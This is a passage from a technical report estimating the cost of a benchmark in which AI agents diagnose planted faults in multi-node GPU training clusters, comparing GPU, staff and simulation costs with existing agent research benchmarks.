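The same reasoning applies to faster versions of a model. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the token price. If the model spends 15 minutes of an episode generating text, fast mode can cut that to 6. The extra token cost is about $7, while renting the cluster for the nine minutes saved would cost $7 for the small one, $59 for the medium one and $473 for the large one. The tester saves that rent only if the next episode can start immediately. If speed is part of the score, the tester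 should use the same mode for every agent.

Using slower, discounted service while a cluster is live costs more than it saves. OpenAI sells batch processing of GPT-6.2 Astra at half price, and background replies within two hours at 30% off, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Waiting two hours for a reply would cost $788 on the medium cluster. The discounts are suitable for marking the answers afterwards.

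Tokens become a noticeable expense when the agent loads very large logs. According to TrustList, input and cache cost twice as much when a request to Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens. Reading all the communication logs of a 128-GPU job, nearly 900,000 tokens at the rate estimated earlier, would cost about $14 the first time. Keeping the logs in the agent's history for another hundred requests would add about $72.

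### Engineers, rehearsals and the human baseline

Few published figures exist for the remaining costs, so the amounts here are planning assumptions. They are based on a rate of $150 an hour for an engineer's time, including overheads.

The software that starts jobs, plants faults, hides the injector, records everything and resets the cluster might take three months, or 480 hours, to write and test, which would cost $72,000. Writing a scenario might take 20 hours, much of it spent making sure the fault produces the intended symptoms every time. Forty scenarios would then cost $120,000.

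Generating variants of a fault is easy, but checking them takes time. Clark and colleagues can combine their 47 basic faults with the services in their test system in 3,623 ways, but their benchmark contains only the 90 problems they have validated from beginning to end. On a training cluster, validation also uses GPUs. If each scenario needs three trial runs on two nodes and a final one on the full cluster, these rehearsals cost about $24,000 for the small suite, $65,000 for the medium one and $396,000 for the large one.

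A medium scenario costs about $4,600 to prepare, including staff time and rehearsals, which is about the cost of four episodes. At that ratio, two trials per scenario are better value than five. The reference suite still uses five so that its budget stays comparable throughout the report.

Having an engineer supervise the suite for eight hours a day over 25 days adds $30,000. The cluster will still run unattended two thirds of the time, so the software must stop safely and send an alert when a reset fails.

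Marking is cheap by comparison. If a model marks the answers and an engineer checks 100 of them at 12 minutes each, the check costs $3,000. Replacing the engineer with a second model would not be worth the saving. When Clark and colleagues tried two other models as graders, they agreed with each other on 97% of answers but with the human expert on only 85% and 88%. The models made some of the same mistakes, and comparing their marks could not reveal those.

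Storage for checkpoints, logs and machine images also costs little, but the tester should keep these files on the cluster's own fast network. At an assumed $0.15 per gigabyte a month, 20 terabytes cost $3,000 a month. Copying a terabyte of logs out of the cloud might cost another $100, which is little enough to ignore. The large cluster would need perhaps five times the storage.

A human baseline shows how hard the scenarios are. An agent that solves 60% of them is far behind experienced engineers if they solve 95%, but slightly ahead if they solve 55%. The engineers need the same cluster, tools and time limit as the agent, and they can't be the people who planted the faults. One attempt at each of the 40 scenarios costs $47,000 in GPU time on the medium cluster, plus $12,000 for the engineers' time at two hours per scenario. Dividing the scenarios among several engineers is better, because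 a baseline from one person mostly reflects that person's skill.

The baseline can also force a longer booking. Its 40 extra episodes bring the medium suite to 30 days, which is too long for a 28-day block, and the next block is 35 days. The extra week costs $112,000 on AWS's H100s. A baseline on only 20 of the scenarios would fit in the 28-day block's spare time but leave room for just three reruns.

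| Cost in thousands of dollars | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time for 200 episodes | 30 | 237 | 1,892 |
| Allowance for spoiled episodes | 1 | 12 | 95 |
| Model usage | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Storage and data transfer | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Checking the marking | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Test software | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Writing 40 scenarios | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Rehearsals | 24 | 65 | 396 |
| Supervision | 30 | 30 | 30 |
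| Human baseline | 18 | 59 | 390 |
| **Total** | **303** | **605** | **3,021** |

Staff costs make up about 78% of the small budget, 39% of the medium one and 8% of the large one. On two nodes, a tester saves most by reusing someone else's scenarios and software. The price of a GPU-hour hardly matters at that size, but it is almost the only thing that matters on 128 nodes.

Testing a second agent costs less than testing the first, because the scenarios, the software and the human baseline already exist. Each additional agent adds about $285,000 on the medium cluster and about $66,000 on the small one.

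These totals use the reference price. A 35-day AWS booking of H100s could fit the medium suite, its full-size rehearsals, ten reruns and the human baseline if the agents finish ten minutes early on average. The booking costs $558,000 and raises the medium total from $605,000 to about $820,000.

### Savings that leave the measurement intact

Running episodes back to back saves the most for the least effort. A tester who runs the full 30 minutes of health checks once a day, and a five-minute version before each of the day's other seven episodes, saves about 73 hours over the suite, or $29,000 on the medium cluster. However, a node that starts to fail in the morning may affect every episode until the next full check. Shuffling the scenarios at least keeps the same ones from being affected every time.

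Restoring a saved state shortens the start and the reset. The tester keeps an image of each node's disk, a checkpoint of the healthy job and a recording of its normal metrics, and restores them after every episode. Cutting ten minutes each time saves about $13,000 over the medium suite. Restoring the disks may not reset GPU clock limits, firmware settings or the error counters in network switches, so the tester has to compare these with their original values separately. The recording of normal metrics also becomes misleading if the provider replaces a node.

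Running several clusters side by side can reduce the unused time in a booking. Two 16-node clusters finish the medium suite in 12.5 days, so the tester can book 32 nodes for 13 days. That booking uses 79,872 GPU-hours, compared with 86,016 for the 28-day block of 16 nodes. It saves $32,000 at AWS's H100 rate and still leaves room for six reruns. Four clusters would save nothing, because they need 6.25 days and the tester has to pay for seven.

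The same method makes the large cluster affordable for the few scenarios that need it. A one-day booking of 128 nodes costs about $128,000 at AWS's H100 rate. The tester could run five large episodes in 15 hours, then split the nodes into eight medium clusters and run 16 medium episodes in the time left.

Clusters that share switches or storage can interfere with one another. For example, a network fault injected into one cluster may slow another, giving the second cluster's agent an extra problem to diagnose. AWS does not let customers choose how servers are grouped within a Capacity Block, so the tester can't assume that each cluster has its own switches. The tester can reduce this risk by running network and storage faults alone and running only crashes and software faults in parallel.

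Interruptible capacity has to be much cheaper to be worth using. At the reclaim rate assumed earlier, 1% of nodes an hour, a medium suite needs about 28% more cluster time to complete its episodes, so the tester breaks even at a discount of about 22%, before counting the wait for replacement nodes. The small suite needs only 3% more time, but the large one would need 12 times as much, which rules it out. Discounts at Nebius also shrank in May, when it raised interruptible prices by 51% and on-demand prices by 29%, according to 赵. A 50% discount before the change would have fallen to about 41%. Like unplanned failures, interruptions remove slow attempts more often than quick ones, and at this rate interruptions would be much more frequent than unplanned failures.

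Releasing the cluster while the agent reads rarely saves money. Under a reservation it saves nothing, because AWS charges for reserved servers whether they run or not. With on-demand servers, the tester has to get the cluster back, and a practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) says that such GPU servers can rarely be started on demand. Even if the nodes were available immediately, checking them and restarting the job would take about 38 minutes, so the tester would save money only if the agent read for longer than that.

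Releasing the nodes while the agent reads would also change the test. The fault may disappear with the nodes, and a stuck process can no longer be examined. Agents also do much of their reading on the live system. In Clark and colleagues' tests, 60% to 72% of the agents' tool calls were commands that inspected the live system without changing it, and agents ran about 19 to 28 of these commands before attempting a repair. It is safer to give the agent the training code and the cluster's documentation before the rental starts, so that it begins the episode prepared. An on-call engineer would normally know these things too.

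### What changes the total most

The table shows how the medium budget of $605,000 changes when one quantity doubles or halves. Doubling the hours also doubles supervision, storage and model usage.

| Quantity | Reference value | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour | $3.08 | $424,000 | $965,000 |
| Nodes | 16 | $433,000 | $948,000 |
| Billed hours per episode | 3 | $400,000 | $1,014,000 |
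| Episodes, by changing trials per scenario | 5 | $462,000 | $890,000 |
| Episodes, by changing the number of scenarios | 40 | $340,000 | $1,134,000 |

Doubling the scenarios is the most expensive change, because each new one also needs writing, rehearsing and a human attempt. It also narrows the margin of error the most. Halving the trials saves $143,000 and, at an ICC of 0.5, reduces precision only slightly.

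Price, nodes and hours are multiplied together, so errors in them compound. If all three were twice their planned values, the medium total would be about $3.1 million, more than the budget for the large cluster.

Some mistakes are easy to spot in a finished budget. If the medium suite comes to 38,400 GPU-hours instead of 76,800, the planner has probably counted only the 90 minutes the agent works. A booking exactly as long as the episodes leaves no room for a rerun. If tokens cost more than the GPUs on a 16-node cluster, the planner has probably priced all the cached input at the full rate, or the agent is sending the entire log with every request.

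A missing budget line for rehearsal is a more serious problem, because the tester will then debug the scenarios during the scored run, at the full cluster's hourly price. A price is only a market average unless it comes from a named seller who will rent out 16 connected nodes for the planned dates. If the number of episodes has no margin of error beside it, the planner may have chosen it by dividing the available money by the cost of an episode.

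## How the bill compares with existing research benchmarks and with training runs

One medium episode uses 384 H100-hours, which is more GPU time than it takes to attempt every task once in most benchmarks that test AI agents on machine-learning research. The whole medium suite is budgeted at $605,000, about the cost of half a day of a large training run.

### What the benchmarks of 2024 and 2025 allowed

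RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR published in 2024, set agents seven research-engineering problems. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a limit of 8 hours on one to six H100s for each problem, so a pass through all seven takes between 56 and 336 H100-hours. The upper figure is too high because it assumes that every problem uses six GPUs. A comparison table in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives larger limits of 8 to 32 hours and 640 GB of GPU memory, as much as eight H100s have. Even if every problem used eight GPUs for 32 hours, a pass would use 1,792 H100-hours, and the medium suite would use 43 times as much.

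In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Each attempt could run for 24 hours on one A10, a much smaller GPU than the H100, so one pass through all 75 took 1,800 GPU-hours. They ran most experiments three times and suggested that teams with less money use only the 22 easiest competitions.

Later teams cut costs. *DataMaster* (2026) uses the 22-competition version and runs four competitions on each GPU. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) gives its own agent two gaming GPUs for 24 hours per competition. It takes rival agents' scores from earlier publications because rerunning all those agents would cost too much.

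Later papers have run PaperBench with both shorter and longer time limits. The original *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 research papers, with three runs per paper and up to 12 hours on one A10 for each run. One pass through the 20 papers takes up to 240 GPU-hours, which is cheap, but the paper estimated $8,000 for the agent's tokens and another $1,320 for a model to grade the results. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) avoids most of these costs by using part of the PaperBench version that never runs the code, with a one-hour limit. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) doubles the original limit to 24 hours and uses a newer GPU, the H20. It puts a full evaluation at about $832 under its grading setup and says that this "materially limits large-scale repeated evaluation". The GPU time for a medium suite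 of cluster-diagnosis tests costs 284 times that $832.

The version without execution is cheaper, but its scores can differ from those on the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues compared the two sets of scores for one model and found a correlation of only 0.48. They recommend the cheaper version as a noisy first indication.

### Larger allowances in 2026

ResearchGym still uses only one GPU. In each of its five tasks, an agent tries to improve on the method in a recent paper, with 12 hours on an A100 per attempt. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates 360 GPU-hours for running each task three times, assuming that every run takes 24 hours. In the main experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues ran each task three times for 12 hours and then continued only the best run of each task for another 12, using 240 GPU-hours in total. The 24-hour limit applied to Claude Code and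 Codex, which they tested separately.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to train a small language model to do well on a particular test. It pairs four models with seven tests and allows 10 hours on one H100 for each of the 28 pairs, or 280 H100-hours per pass. Because of the cost, only the leading agents got three passes. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) still used the same limits of one GPU and 10 hours.

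By autumn, some benchmarks allowed each run a whole server or more. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) gives each run eight A100s. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of ten agents 1,000 GPU-hours over six days to turn a 30-billion-parameter base model into a useful assistant. Each agent could hold up to 16 of a shared cluster's 64 GPUs at once.

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave agents several nodes in one of its six tasks. The other five run on a single node. In the multi-node task, the agent has four hours and 16 GB300 GPUs, spread over four nodes, to build software that serves 28 language models to users. It has to decide which models to keep in memory, how many copies of each to run and where to send each request. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, scored 0.510, compared with 0.460 for NVIDIA's own software.

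That task has as many GPUs as the small reference cluster and twice as many nodes, so multi-node tests of agents are feasible. But it does not test diagnosis, because nobody plants a fault and the agent never has to explain a failure. The benchmarks closest to diagnosis, *DDBench* and SREGym, include faults to find but have no GPU cluster. None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can find out why a multi-node training job failed.

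### All of them at one set of prices

The table compares one pass through each benchmark with one pass through the 40 reference scenarios. It prices H100s at the reference $3.08 and GB300s at the B300 planning price of $10.85. The A10 price of $1.50 comes from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The table also uses that price for ResearchGym's A100s, which probably understates their cost. RSI Arena ran on a workstation chip, the RTX PRO 6000, and the study's total cost implies a price of about $3.23 an hour.

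| Test | GPUs and time per attempt | Attempts per pass | GPU-hours per pass | GPU cost | Model usage and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1–6 H100s, 8 hours | 7 | 56–336 | $172–1,035 | – |
| MLE-bench | 1 A10, 24 hours | 75 | 1,800 | $2,700 | about $2,800 |
| PaperBench | 1 A10, 12 hours | 20 | 240 | $360 | $9,320 |
| ResearchGym | 1 A100, 12 hours | 5 | 60 | $90 | up to $50 |
| PostTrainBench | 1 H100, 10 hours | 28 | 280 | $862 | under $35 to $910 |
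| RSI Arena, first stage | up to 16 RTX PRO 6000s, 6 days | 1 | up to 1,000 | $3,230 | up to $300 |
| Singularity-Bench | 1–16 GB300s, 4–12 hours | 6 | about 350 | $3,800 | $4–425 |
| Small reference suite | 16 H100s, 3 hours | 40 | 1,920 | $5,914 | $800 |
| Medium reference suite | 128 H100s, 3 hours | 40 | 15,360 | $47,309 | $800 |
| Large reference suite | 1,024 H100s, 3 hours | 40 | 122,880 | $378,470 | $1,600 |

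Five trials of the medium suite use 76,800 H100-hours, about 230 times the highest figure for one pass through RE-Bench. Much of that gap comes from repetition, which would increase the compute used by any benchmark. A single pass through the medium suite uses 46 times the RE-Bench figure. The small suite is much closer to existing practice, since a pass costs less than one through PaperBench, though preparing its scenarios costs far more than running them.

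In the *AI evals* article, the benchmark that uses the most H100-hours is The Well, a collection of physics simulations used to test neural networks rather than agents. The article calculates that comparing four types of network across all 16 datasets takes 3,840 H100-hours. The medium suite uses exactly 20 times as many.

Tests that need little or no GPU time cost far less per attempt. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. That would pay for about 34 medium episodes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks at roughly $800, which is less than one medium episode costs.

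DDBench limits each attempt to $5 of tokens, 30 minutes and 450 steps. Its ten models made 620 attempts at the 31 hardest bugs, so the tokens for those attempts cost at most $3,100, which is less than the cost of three medium episodes.

### Why a diagnosis test cannot be as cheap

Some benchmarks are cheap because their designers chose cheap tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers and kept only experiments that needed no more than 24 GB of GPU memory, so that other researchers could repeat the test. That is a good reason, but the same limit would exclude every failure that occurs between nodes.

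Research benchmarks can also cut the GPU allowance without changing the task much. One agent tested by Chan and colleagues won medals in 9.1% of competitions without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. In RSI Arena, Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after using 19 of its 1,000 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used nearly their full allowance. ResearchGym's agents usually stopped improving after about nine hours, and another 12 hours did not help.

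Less of a diagnosis test can be cut to save money, because the agent has to examine the cluster itself, including the healthy nodes it needs to rule out.

Singularity-Bench's time limits add up to 262 GB300-hours per agent, but Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues report using about 350. If the agents used all their time, checking and scoring their work took about a quarter of the total. In the reference episode, the agent's own work accounts for only half of the bill, so reusing a healthy cluster for the next episode saves more than it would in a research benchmark.

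The usual ways of shrinking a test don't help much either. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers have cut some tests of language models to a hundredth of their size and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the best reduction is 2 to 3.5 times, which comes from keeping only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. The article identifies no general method for shrinking benchmarks that involve training.

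If the reduction for agents carried over to the medium suite, its GPU bill would fall from $237,000 to between $68,000 and $118,000. But the method requires an established benchmark, because the tester first needs results from many agents on the same scenarios, and nobody has those yet. The remaining scenarios would be useful for ranking agents, but they would give a biased estimate of how often an agent succeeds because the tester would have removed the easy and the hard ones.

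### What an hour of a large run costs

At the reference price, an hour of a run the size of Llama 3's costs

16,384 GPUs × $3.08 ≈ $50,463

whether the GPUs are training or waiting for someone to find a broken cable. The table converts the cost of the reference suites into hours of that run.

| Suite | GPU time equals | Full bill equals |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 35 minutes | 6 hours |
| Medium | 4 hours 41 minutes | 12 hours |
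| Large | 37 hours 30 minutes | 60 hours |

At this price, the 54 days of the run for which Meta reported interruptions would have cost about $65 million. The full bill for the medium suite is 0.9% of that. Meta has since designed a fault-tolerant training system for runs on 100,000 GPUs. The medium suite uses as much GPU time as 46 minutes of a run that size, and its full bill would pay for about two hours.

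Tencent's engineers described a slowdown on 4,096 GPUs that wasted about $73,000 of computing, nearly a third of the cost of the GPU time in a medium suite.

These comparisons show how much money is at stake, but a test saves money only if it leads the developer to choose a better agent or to stop a bad one from working unsupervised. If the chosen agent shortened Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions by an average of 1 minute 43 seconds each, the saving would cover the full medium bill.

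That calculation is too generous, because only three of the interruptions needed significant work by engineers. If the agent helped only with those, it would have to save four hours on each. It could plausibly save that much on silent corruption, which can take engineers days to trace, but not on a failure they would have solved in 90 minutes.

If an agent wrongly stops a healthy run and the restart takes 20 minutes, the idle GPUs cost about $16,800, not counting the training steps lost since the last checkpoint. A test suite that revealed this tendency could pay for itself after 36 avoided restarts, but 40 scenarios could easily miss an error that appears in only a few percent of cases.

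The comparison also assumes the developer learns something from the results. A developer choosing between two agents whose success rates are 10 points apart could spend $890,000 testing both and still not know which to use. Finding out whether either agent is good enough to work alone is a better use of the money.

A frontier developer can therefore afford the medium suite, and the main question is whether it is the most useful test to run. But a company that trains on 1,024 GPUs pays $3,154 an hour for its cluster, so the medium suite would cost it as much as running the whole cluster for eight days. Such a company would do better to rely on a published result, if one existed.

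### Who can pay for an independent test

Only groups that can afford the test could publish results, and outside evaluators already struggle to pay much smaller bills. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. It estimates that running PaperBench three times on each of six models costs more than $150,000 in total.

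The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has grown to 29,923 attempts, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), but many combinations of model, agent software and benchmark are still missing because the tests are expensive. Those attempts cost a few dollars each, so the gaps will be much larger for a benchmark that costs $1,183 per attempt.

At the reference prices, a public comparison of six agents would cost about $2.03 million on the medium cluster and $633,000 on the small one.

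An outside group can still learn something with an ordinary benchmark budget. One pass through PaperBench costs $9,680, which would buy eight medium episodes or 65 small ones. Eight medium episodes could show that an agent can find a slow node among 16. If someone else had already prepared enough scenarios, 65 small episodes on different faults would measure an agent's success rate to within about 12 percentage points. A public set of tested scenarios, with the software to run them, may therefore help outside evaluators most, because it would remove most of the small suite's cost.

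Sharing the results would also reduce costs. According to the article, laboratories, academics and auditors keep paying for the same evaluations because they publish only a final score. One expensive run can serve many later studies, as with NAS-Bench-101, a large table of training results that researchers computed once so that others could look them up. For a cluster test, it would be worth publishing the logs, the agent's commands and the state of the nodes for every episode, because another team could reuse them without renting a cluster.

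### Donated and shared clusters

A donated cluster would remove the largest item from the $605,000 medium bill, the approximately $361,000 of GPU time for scored episodes, reruns, rehearsals and human attempts. The evaluator would still need about $244,000, mainly for engineers. Donated GPUs would help least with the small suite, whose bill would stay almost the same.

RSI Arena is the best available example of a shared cluster. Huang and colleagues ran ten agents on 64 GPUs, whereas giving each agent its own 16 would have taken 160. The whole study, including a second stage, trial runs and scoring, used about 13,000 GPU-hours and would have cost about $47,000 at on-demand prices. Sharing worked because the agents spent part of their time choosing data and writing code, so they seldom all used GPUs at once. When the cluster was full, jobs waited in a queue, and one job for eight GPUs waited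 nearly 31 hours.

A diagnosis test gains less from sharing. All 16 nodes have to be free at once and stay reserved while the agent reads, so other users cannot use them during that time. A cluster the size of RSI Arena's is also too small, with half the GPUs that one medium episode needs. On a large enough university cluster, the operator would have to let the tester break network links and exhaust storage while other people's jobs were running. Few operators are likely to agree to that, though they might allow crashes and software faults on nodes set aside for testing.

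A shared cluster has an advantage over a rented one because it runs real jobs from other users. These jobs compete for switches and storage, and a restarting job can preempt them, as happened at Meta. A tester who wants to include such effects needs a shared cluster, but the effects would differ from one trial to the next, so agents would have to face the same scenarios at about the same time for a fair comparison.

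The most practical arrangement may be for a large developer to host the test. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs can be divided into 128 medium clusters, so it could run all 200 episodes in two rounds of three hours each. Scenarios that disturb shared switches or storage would have to run separately, which might add a few days on a small part of the cluster. The developer would lose a few hours of training, while an outsider with 16 rented nodes would need 25 days to run the test.

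It would be hard to keep the evaluation independent of the host, especially if the host's own agent is one of those under test. The host controls the machines and can record every fault, so it could train its next agent on the same scenarios. Replacing all 40 scenarios would cost the evaluator about $185,000. The evaluator should at least choose the scenarios, run the injection software, decide which episodes to repeat, and have the right to publish the results, including bad ones. A cloud company that doesn't sell a diagnosis agent would be a better host, although it might not want the public to see how its clusters fail.

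## What simulated episodes cost to build, run and check

Running a simulated version of the medium episode costs between about $5 and $170, compared with $1,203 for a real one including model usage. The simulated figure excludes the cost of building the simulation and of checking on a real cluster that agents get similar results there.

The table lists four substitutes, from the least realistic to the most, with the real episode for comparison.

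| Type of episode | Machines | Running cost per episode | Building cost | What the agent cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from past incidents | None | $5 | $60,000 | Ask for more evidence |
| Replayed recordings | One ordinary server | $21 | $83,000 | Restart the job, repair it, or run a test that nobody recorded |
| Interactive simulator | One large server or one GPU | $30 | $348,000 | Use any command the builders did not foresee |
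| Two real nodes imitating 16 | 16 GPUs | $168 | $133,000 | Examine the imitated nodes |
| Real medium episode | 128 GPUs | $1,203 | $257,000 | – |

The running costs include the usual $20 for model usage, except for incident questions, where it is $5 because the agent has less to read. The building costs are planning assumptions for 40 scenarios, with engineers at $150 an hour. Those for recordings, the simulator and the imitated cluster are in addition to the $257,000 cost of the real suite's scenarios, rehearsals and injection software. Checking any of the four types costs about $35,000 in GPU time.

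### Questions written from past incidents

In this kind of test, the agent receives the evidence from a real failure and writes down the cause. OpenAI built one, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, from 20 of its own research and engineering bottlenecks, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the code and the files the run left behind, but no access to a cluster.

*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for distributed systems in general, turning 120 real bugs from 11 widely used systems into tasks in which the agent has to find the cause in the code. The agents repeatedly showed tunnel vision, which the paper attributes partly to their lack of an explicit structure for reasoning. Testers can find weaknesses like this without renting GPUs.

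Two hundred questions cost about $1,000 to run. Writing one might take ten hours of work, or $1,500, mostly to confirm that the recorded cause is the true one. A company like OpenAI has already paid to investigate its incidents, so it can turn them into questions cheaply. An outside tester has no incidents of its own and would have to persuade a company to share its logs.

The format also makes the task easier in a way that is hard to correct. Whoever chooses the evidence already knows the cause, and a tidy selection can point to it. On a live cluster, the agent also has to decide which of 16 nodes' logs to open.

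### Recording a failure once and replaying it

A recording leaves that decision to the agent. The tester runs each scenario once on the real cluster, without an agent, and saves the logs, metrics and traces from every node. Later agents can then search them as if the failure had just happened. Recording the 40 reference scenarios costs

40 scenarios × 384 GPU-hours × $3.08 ≈ $47,309

The tester pays the $47,309 for the recordings once. Testing a new agent on 200 replayed episodes then costs about $4,200, compared with about $241,000 for 200 real ones. If ten agents each run 200 replayed episodes, the recordings add less than $24 to the cost of each episode.

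The best precedent is NAS-Bench-101, a table of training results for research on neural architecture search, in which an algorithm looks for a good network design. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, building the table took more than 100 TPU-years of training (a TPU is Google's own AI chip). Comparing search algorithms with the table takes almost no compute, whereas each run would otherwise have taken between 1 and more than 100 GPU-hours. The 40 recordings take less than 2% of the 876,000 chip-hours in 100 TPU-years.

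The comparison is limited because an agent can type any command. A search algorithm needs only a design's performance, which the researchers could compute for every design in the table. An agent might restart the job on any group of the 16 nodes to see whether the fault is among them. There are 65,535 possible groups, so even at five minutes per restart, recording them all would take about 228 days and cost $2.2 million for a single scenario.

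The tester can still record results in advance for the tests an agent is most likely to run. The 90 minutes normally set aside for the agent can be used for this, since no agent is working. Sixteen nodes form 120 pairs, and eight pairs can test their links at the same time, so 15 rounds cover every pair. If each round takes 288 seconds, as ByteDance's network tests do, all 15 take 72 minutes. An agent that checks whether node 3 can exchange data with node 11 would then get a measured result.

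Testers may permanently lose evidence they don't save during a run, because they can't always recreate it later on one machine. *DDBench* warns that rerunning a single process does not consistently recover signals such as cluster logs and the state of each copy of the data. Lablup's operators had no record of training speed at each step, so they identified slow nodes only after noticing that some sessions ran slower than others. Slow nodes don't always produce an error code, so an agent with only that cluster's logs might have found no sign of them.

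Collecting too much detail can distort the failure. Zhou and colleagues put the slowdown from fine-grained profilers at 5% to 30%, which could hide a mild fault or look like one. Their system, ARGUS, causes a slowdown of less than 2%. It compresses about 10 MB of raw GPU events per GPU per step to 2.7 KB.

At 20 seconds per step, an hour of raw events from 128 GPUs would fill about 230 GB, and 40 such recordings about 9.2 TB. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-GPU cluster produces 6 to 60 GB a minute, which implies only 5 to 46 GB per recording. Even storing all 9.2 TB would cost about $1,400 a month at the price assumed earlier. The compressed version of all 40 recordings would fit in 2.5 GB, but it contains statistical summaries, and an agent may need the exact order of events. ARGUS also keeps the full traces for this reason.

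Someone also has to remove the traces of the injection. In a cluster recording, the name of the injection script might appear in a process list, or its start time in a system log. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which tests diagnosis of faults in AI agent systems, strips out fault markers and labels before the diagnosis and stores the answers separately. The $83,000 building cost allows $12,000 for removing traces, at two hours per scenario, and $24,000 for software that lets the agent query the recording.

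A recording captures one occurrence of a fault, so repeated trials on it show how much the agent varies but not how much the fault varies between occurrences. Five replays of a broken link all contain the same timeout on the same GPU, while on a real cluster a different healthy GPU might report the timeout first each time. Recording half the scenarios a second time would cost another $23,700 and give some idea of how much this variation matters.

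### A simulator the agent can use

The next step up is a simulated cluster that the agent can log into. If the agent checks a GPU's temperature or restarts the job, the software computes what a real cluster would return. Published training simulators are built only to predict how fast a job will run with given settings, so that engineers can choose settings without tying up a cluster.

| System | Machines | Time to simulate | Error in predicted speed |
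|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | CPU servers | 7 minutes for a 64-GPU job | Under 5% |
| Phantora | One GPU and a CPU server | 15 seconds per step of a 128-GPU job | 2.9% on average |
| SimAI | CPU servers | 1 to 2 minutes per step of a 4-GPU job | Under 4% on up to 1,024 GPUs |
| *Charon* (2026) | – | – | Under 3.74% in training on a large cluster |
| PrismLLM | Two or more GPU nodes | About as long as the real step | 0.58% on average |

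ASTRA-sim, an older simulator, was much less accurate when SimAI's developers tested it. Its predictions for communication inside a server were off by an average of 52% for H100s and 75% for A100s. SimAI is slow in the table because it simulates individual network packets, whereas Phantora calculates each transfer's share of the available bandwidth.

*Maya* (Yarlagadda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) simulates a training job without using a GPU. It runs the unmodified training program on CPUs and intercepts every call the program makes to a GPU. It records each requested operation, skips the arithmetic and lets the program continue. A trained model then estimates how long each operation would have taken, and a second program combines the estimates into a timeline for the whole job.

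Maya took 25 minutes to simulate a job on 16,000 GPUs. Yarlagadda and colleagues had no cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs to compare it with, so the result shows how fast Maya runs but not how accurate it is at that scale. Its accuracy on 64 H100s is also uncertain, because the paper's text puts about 90% of predictions within 1% of the measured time, while a figure caption puts 90% within 10%.

Even a perfect score on these measures would not show that a simulator can reproduce a fault. A hung job has no step time to predict, and in a slowdown the simulator could predict the step time correctly but omit the error counter that identifies the bad link.

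The shortcuts that make simulators fast also tend to remove faults. Maya looks for GPUs that do identical work, simulates one of them and copies the result to the rest, which erases the difference between a faulty node and healthy nodes with the same work. Maya and Phantora also skip the real arithmetic, so neither could simulate a scenario in which the only symptom is a wrong loss. Phantora's output looks like that of a real run, except that the loss is meaningless.

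Nobody seems to have measured how faithfully a training simulator reproduces the symptoms of faults. SimAI's developers left simulating faults in training to future work. *LM-SimBench* (2026), a benchmark for training simulators, scores them on step time, the time taken by individual operations and how well they help engineers choose settings, so a simulator could score well without modelling faults.

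Some simulators do model failures, but for purposes other than testing diagnosis. *SPARe* (2026) explains that ASTRA-sim and a similar tool, Calculon, are mainly for studying speed. It therefore uses other software to simulate failed exchanges, checkpoints and restarts over a long run, to estimate how much time a recovery method saves. *AIReSim* (2026) simulates the reliability of large training clusters. Such tools could help a tester choose a realistic mix of faults, but an agent needs log messages and sensor readings to diagnose a fault.

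Out-of-memory crashes are the most promising exception. Maya tracks every allocation, so it can detect when a job would run out of memory, and it also flags invalid memory accesses. An agent could investigate an out-of-memory crash on a CPU server, change a setting and try again. Each simulated run of a 64-GPU job would take seven minutes, about as long as a real restart, but would cost cents.

For most other faults, the builder would have to write the symptoms by hand. If a simulated network card fails, its error counters, the system log, the communication library's messages and the speed of every other node all have to agree. If they don't, the agent may diagnose a defect in the simulator instead of the simulated fault. Commands the builder didn't expect cause a similar problem, because an empty reply can look like a symptom.

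The size of existing simulators gives some idea of the work involved. Maya has about 5,500 lines of code, Phantora about 11,000 and SimAI more than 10,000, and none of them simulates the symptoms of hardware faults. One engineer working for a year would cost $288,000, and ten hours per scenario would add $60,000, for a total of $348,000. This total is the least certain figure in the budget and could easily double.

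### Two real nodes imitating sixteen

An emulator runs part of the cluster on real hardware. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Jia, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes PrismLLM, which Alibaba uses to reproduce large jobs on a few machines. In common configurations it needs only two nodes. One runs the real training program on its eight GPUs. The other stands in for the rest of the cluster by waiting as long as each missing GPU would have spent on a calculation, then exchanging data with the first node.

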